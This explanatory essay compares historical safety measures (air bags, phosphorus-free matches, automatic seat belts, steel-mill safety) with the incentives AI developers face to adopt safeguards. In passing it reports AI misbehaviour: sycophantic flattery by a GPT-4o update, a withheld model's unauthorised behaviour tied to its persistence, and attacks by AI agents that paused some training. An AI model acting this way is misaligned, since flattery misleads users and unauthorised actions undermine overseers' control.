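In July 1969 the US government proposed requiring every new car to protect its occupants automatically in a crash, starting in January 1972. General Motors told regulators in 1970 that it would put air bags in all its cars by 1975, first as an option and then as standard equipment. In 1973 it cut its plan for the 1974 and 1975 models from 1 million cars to 150,000. It built about 10,000 cars with air bags over three model years and then stopped, according to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, part of a 1982 study for the US Congress. *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) counts about 11,000, including a test fleet of Chevrolets.

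GM said that too few customers wanted air bags, but its officials later acknowledged that this was partly because the company had failed to promote them. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, which draws on interviews with dealers and consumers, found that a seller would first have to calm people's fears and doubts about air bags. *GM and Air Bag Decade Delay* accuses GM of deliberately discouraging interest in the few cars it made with them.

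Car makers volunteered to install air bags or automatic seat belts several times, always when the government was proposing a rule, and cut their plans whenever the rule was delayed. They may have been waiting for a rule that would also bind their competitors, or they may have made the promises to prevent one. The second explanation fits better, because the industry fought the rule in court and lobbied presidents against it. A company worried only about moving first would have welcomed the rule. GM had a safer product ready and withdrew it, but its case probably fails the third part of the test for this reason.

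The Reagan administration cancelled the rule. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary, according to ELR's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States v. State Farm* (1983). The government then adopted a new rule, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a Department of Justice brief. Car makers could satisfy it with automatic belts, which were cheaper than air bags. Congress did not specifically require air bags until December 1991, when a law gave car makers until September 1998 to install them in all new cars and light trucks.

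By 1991 several makers were already fitting driver's air bags as standard, and Chrysler was advertising them. The weaker rule probably helped, because once every car needed some form of automatic protection, an air bag cost a maker only the difference between a bag and an automatic belt. A minimum standard of this kind lowers *C*, the added cost in the condition for releasing a safer product alone, even for companies that go beyond the standard.

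Tsoy also finds in his model of AI suppliers that a minimum safety level raises investment in safety. But stricter rules reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market. OpenAI complied with the European watermark rule within months, whereas 29 years passed between the first air-bag proposal and the final deadline. A developer that expects a similar delay has little reason to prepare for a rule.

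### How Diamond Match gave up a patent

Match factories used white phosphorus, whose fumes rotted workers' jawbones. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) reports that investigators who visited 15 of the 16 American factories around 1909 found more than 150 cases of "phossy jaw", four of them fatal. European governments had tried ventilation rules, dental inspections and limits on working hours, but cases kept appearing. Denmark banned white phosphorus matches in 1874 and recorded no more cases in the following years. Seven European countries signed a treaty against the matches in 1906.

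According to Moss (1994), *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, nearly everyone involved in the United States supported a ban on phosphorus matches. But no state wanted to act first, because its factories might move to another state, and the federal government had no power to regulate trade within a state. Reformers and business leaders therefore asked Congress to tax the matches out of existence. This resembles a case where companies would accept a safer product if their rivals had to sell it too. The evidence is indirect, though, because the states feared acting first and the manufacturers may not have.

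A safer match also had to be available. Chemists had known about non-poisonous red phosphorus since 1845, but it doesn't catch fire from friction alone, so matches made with it needed a special striking surface. Phosphorus sesquisulphide solved this problem. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent, and in 1910 one of its chemists adapted the European formula to the more humid American climate. Diamond gave up its exclusive rights in January 1911, after President Taft publicly asked it to.

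The next year Congress imposed a tax of 2 cents per hundred, or 10 cents on a box of 500, on white phosphorus matches made after 1 July 1913. It also banned imports from the same date. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the combination of the tax and the safe substitute with ending the disease among matchmakers.

Ward and the Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* both call Diamond generous. It may have been, but it also stood to gain from a tax that stopped its rivals from selling the poisonous matches. Congress would probably have been reluctant to pass the tax while Diamond owned the best alternative, since that would have given Diamond much of the market. Free access to the formula does not seem to have been enough by itself, since the reformers kept campaigning for the tax.

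In 1900, Sweden passed a narrower law that banned the sale of white phosphorus matches but not their manufacture, presumably so that factories could keep exporting them. Between 1901 and 1905, 27 of about 1,100 workers in those factories fell ill, compared with 6 of 600 between 1911 and 1915. The rate fell by more than half, but the disease persisted, and in 1920 Sweden banned manufacture too. A rule that covers only part of a company's market may leave much of the harm in place, as OpenAI's Europe-only watermark also suggests.

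### What publishing a method can do

AI developers often publish their safety methods, as Anthropic did with its jailbreak filters and OpenAI with textGrain. In this respect they resemble Diamond more than Liggett, which allegedly used its patent to shut others out.

But a published method is further from a finished product than the match formula was, and even that formula had to be adapted before it worked in American weather. Another developer can't copy the probe in Anthropic's cheaper filter, because its model computes different numbers from Claude's. It has to train its own probe and then check how often it stops harmless requests. This may take a large company weeks, and a small one may not have the staff for it.

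Publication lowers *C* but does not reduce *S*, the profit a developer loses when users leave for a rival without the safeguard. The sesquisulphide match had no such disadvantage, because it lit as easily as the poisonous one. A filter against weapons requests is similar, since few customers would ever notice it. Publishing a method for making a chatbot less flattering would probably have less effect, because developers already know how to do this and worry that people will like the chatbot less.

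This may be the best argument for spending public money on research into safeguards that users don't notice. A government that pays for this research and gives the results away can reduce costs for every developer at once, without a treaty or a new law. It would still need something like the tax for safeguards that users dislike.

### Safety sold in the same package

Liggett could shelve XA without changing any cigarette it already sold. Shelving a safer feature is much harder when it is part of something customers want.

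Volkswagen sold its automatic seat belts in this way. From 1975 to early 1981 it built 400,000 cars with belts that closed around the driver automatically, about forty times the number of cars GM put on the road with air bags. The belts came in a luxury package expensive enough that few people would have bought it for the belts alone. Owners of small Volkswagens with automatic belts died at about half the rate of owners of the same model with ordinary belts, although the two groups may have driven differently.

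The same can happen with AI models. Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $10 million because it writes better code, but its more honest answers would drive away users worth $2 million. If the same training produces both changes, the developer releases the model and earns an extra $8 million. If the developer can remove the honesty without harming the code, it will be tempted to do so and earn the full $10 million. Competition to release more capable models therefore spreads a safety improvement only while developers can't cheaply separate it from the added capability.

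GPT-5 is a partial example. It was OpenAI's new flagship model, so the company had strong reasons to release it even if users disliked its less flattering manner. OpenAI later changed the unpopular tone and kept the rest. Volkswagen had a similar problem with its automatic seat belts, an estimated 22 per cent of which ended up disconnected.

A developer can also keep a safer version off the market because it is less capable. After withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI did not return to an older version that was probably less flattering, because doing so would have meant losing other improvements.

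System cards show that greater ability can itself make a newer model more dangerous. A model that is better at biology in general is usually better at dangerous biology too. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models "medium" risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Deep research, a later product that searches the web and writes reports, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help when OpenAI tested it without its safeguards.

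That test also shows that a developer may have two versions of the same model, one with safeguards and one without. If the safeguard is a filter, the developer can switch it off without making the model worse at the work customers pay for. Filters are as easy to leave out as Liggett's palladium, whereas behavior a model learns in training is harder to remove. Access limits, watermarks and age checks are also easy to leave out. Pressure from competitors deserves the most attention for safeguards of this kind.

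OpenAI apparently could not remove GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised behaviour in time without losing its useful persistence, so it withheld the whole model. A separate filter would have been easier to drop, but it would also have let OpenAI sell the rest of the improvement.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

When Ford offered seat belts in the 1950s, one in seven buyers of its new cars ordered them. This was far more than Ford had expected, and it counted against American car makers' long-standing claim that safety did not sell. The demand was enough to make seat belts worthwhile as an optional extra, but most buyers went without. Far fewer buyers chose GM's air bags twenty years later.

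GM struggled partly because customers could not see how well an air bag worked, and even the engineers had little evidence to show them. Smith wrote in 1977 that GM's air-bag cars had covered more than 400 million miles, still too few for a valid conclusion about safety. At the American average of roughly 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about 10 people would have died over that distance without air bags. If the bags prevented 40 per cent of deaths, as the government then estimated, about 6 would have died, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

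Buyers of AI have the same problem. They notice within minutes whether a chatbot is friendly or refuses too much, but they are unlikely to see a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 100,000. A company that tries it on 5,000 employees has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a case, so a version that halves the risk will probably look the same. The company will then choose on price and ability, even if its managers want the safer version.

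Published crash ratings made it easier to compare the safety of cars. In the 1980s, these ratings, laws requiring seat belts, and a long public advertising campaign slowly increased demand for safer cars. Independent tests of chatbots could have a similar effect if they measure what happens to ordinary users and if buyers trust the testers. Developers' own system cards are less useful for comparing chatbots because each company chooses its own tests.

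Business customers have a better reason to pay, because they may bear the cost of a chatbot's mistakes. In Tsoy's model, what they gain from a safer chatbot grows with competition. For two competing firms, each firm's sales are

*x* = (2 − γ − 2*c* + γ*d*) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ)),

where *c* is the firm's cost per sale, including the cost of accidents, and *d* is its competitor's. Both are fractions of the highest price anyone would pay. γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two products are. Before fixed fees and spending on safety, profit is proportional to *x*².

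Suppose both firms start with costs of 0.5, and a safer model lowers one firm's costs to 0.4. If their products are quite different (γ = 0.2), that firm's profit rises by 49 per cent and its competitor's falls by about 4 per cent. If the products are nearly the same (γ = 0.9), that firm's profit rises by 86 per cent and its competitor's falls by 30 per cent. So close competition between travel agencies can make each keener on a safer chatbot, because customers easily move to whichever agency has lower costs.

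The developer that supplies the chatbot doesn't receive all of this benefit. If extra safety training costs the developer $5 million and raises the agencies' combined profits by $8 million, but the developer can collect only half of that gain in fees, it would lose $1 million. It would not do the training unless the agencies paid more or did some of the work themselves. Tsoy's conclusions also come from a model without market data, so they show why businesses might pay for safety but not how often they do.

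Government purchasing can encourage or discourage the release of safer models. The Pentagon used it against limits on Claude, but an agency could also demand more protection. A large contract would then partly offset the loss of customers who preferred a less restricted model.

Insurers could also reward safer companies, as American reformers hoped when they campaigned for workers' compensation in the early 1900s. Employers would pay premiums into a fund for injured workers, and those with fewer accidents would pay less. According to the Department of Labor, the discounts had little effect because average premiums were so low that a good safety record saved an employer hardly anything. The insurers' inspectors were more useful because they visited factories, pointed out dangerous practices and helped employers correct them.

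The same arithmetic would apply to AI. A 20 per cent discount on a premium of $1 million saves $200,000 a year, which is not much to a developer that expects a safeguard to cost it several million in sales. An insurer that refused to cover a company without certain safeguards would have more influence. But it would need a way to inspect the model, and it might have too few past severe accidents to go on to set a sensible premium.

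Most of the evidence, including the trials of flattering chatbots, suggests that consumers care more about ability, price and pleasantness than about safety. Business customers are more likely to pay for safety when they would suffer the losses themselves and can tell which product is safer. They have much less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers from things like fake reviews or weapons, just as people who bought matches had little reason to consider the damage to workers' jaws.

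### Rivals that anyone can download

How likely a safeguard is to spread depends on the size of the company that adopts it as well as the number of competitors. After GM dropped its air-bag programme, Mercedes-Benz told the government that it would fit air bags in all its 1982 models for the United States. Mercedes-Benz sold only about 50,000 cars a year there, so other makers could ignore it, though they would have found GM much harder to ignore. In AI, a safeguard probably puts more pressure on competitors if the largest chatbot company adopts it than if a small one does.

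Unlike most competitors, an open-weight model can remain available even if its developer later decides to withdraw it. If one company makes its chatbot refuse certain requests, some users will download a free model that answers them, and may accept slightly worse answers. The closer the free model is in ability, the more users the company loses, which raises *S*. A capable free model also makes the safeguard less effective against deliberate misuse, since the people the safeguard is meant to stop are the most willing to go to the trouble of switching.

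How long a safeguard holds back a dangerous ability therefore depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Amodei estimates that American developers rarely lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months, but this is only a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models, because not all Chinese developers publish their weights and some developers elsewhere do. If the gap is nine months and a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, a filter on that model may keep the ability from becoming widely available until about October.

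Nine months can still be valuable. If the danger is hacking, software companies can use the time to fix the weaknesses that the new model finds. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because a vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks usually takes longer. Even after nine months, a filter stops people who lack the equipment to run the open model.

The tax on matches would have worked much less well if shops could have bought poisonous ones from abroad. Congress also banned imports, which prevented this and may have been meant to. Customs officers can stop a crate of matches, but they can do little about a model file that has already been copied to thousands of computers. A binding rule on AI companies would therefore remove less of the competitive disadvantage than the match law did, unless it also covered the release of open weights and enough other countries adopted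 it.

Some developers define danger in a way that makes it harder to justify a release by pointing to rivals. According to METR's comparison, OpenAI measures how much its model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Google DeepMind also measures some weapons risks against a baseline without generative AI. Under these definitions, a competitor's new open-weight model doesn't make the company's own model count as less dangerous. Meta's threshold and OpenAI's competitor clause still allow those companies to cite rivals as a justification.

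### Safeguards that spread before the law required them

Competitors sometimes copy a safety measure voluntarily. In the early twentieth century, U.S. Steel covered the open gears in its mills and adopted nine-tenths of the 6,000 suggestions its safety committee received. Its accident rate fell by 43 per cent within a few years. Other steel companies imitated it, and Jones and Laughlin reported a fall of 71 per cent.

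These companies had practical reasons to copy U.S. Steel. Juries were becoming more sympathetic to injured workers, and insurance against their claims was expensive. Customers didn't dislike steel from a safer mill, so *S* was close to zero. Even so, the Department of Labor notes that such programmes were far from universal. U.S. Steel and other large firms that had started paying injured workers voluntarily soon supported laws requiring every employer to do the same.

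Published safety frameworks have followed a similar course in AI. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company published one that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published them, so at least eight of the twenty had not kept the promise, though some of them had signed later.

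Imitation probably explains the first few frameworks, and government pressure probably explains many of the rest. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, seems to have covered only three. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the European Union has issued a code of practice for the same kind of risk. Incidents are a less likely explanation, because the attacks by AI agents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training happened in 2026, after most of the frameworks were written.

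More companies copied the easier parts of the frameworks. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability, and eleven cover protecting the weights from theft. Nine include conditions for stopping a release, eight include conditions for stopping development, and seven include a promise to test a model hard enough to find its full abilities. These figures count written commitments, so they are weak evidence of how well companies keep them. Two months after METR published the figures, Anthropic dropped its original promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards.

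Protection against biological misuse has spread further than text watermarks. Eleven of the twelve frameworks name biological or chemical weapons as a danger; the exception is from Cohere, which mainly serves businesses. A framework doesn't prove that a company has an effective filter, but Anthropic's results suggest that cost is no longer much of an obstacle to having one.

Developers have several reasons to adopt a safeguard against helping users make biological weapons, even if a rival does not. Very few paying customers want such help, and a company whose chatbot helped cause an epidemic would be unlikely to survive the lawsuits. Governments also take an interest in these weapons, and companies can use some of the same public tests to check models for dangerous knowledge. A safeguard against flattery has few of these advantages. The harm from flattery is spread over many conversations,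 no single case threatens the company, and the users whom the safeguard protects may be the first to complain about it.
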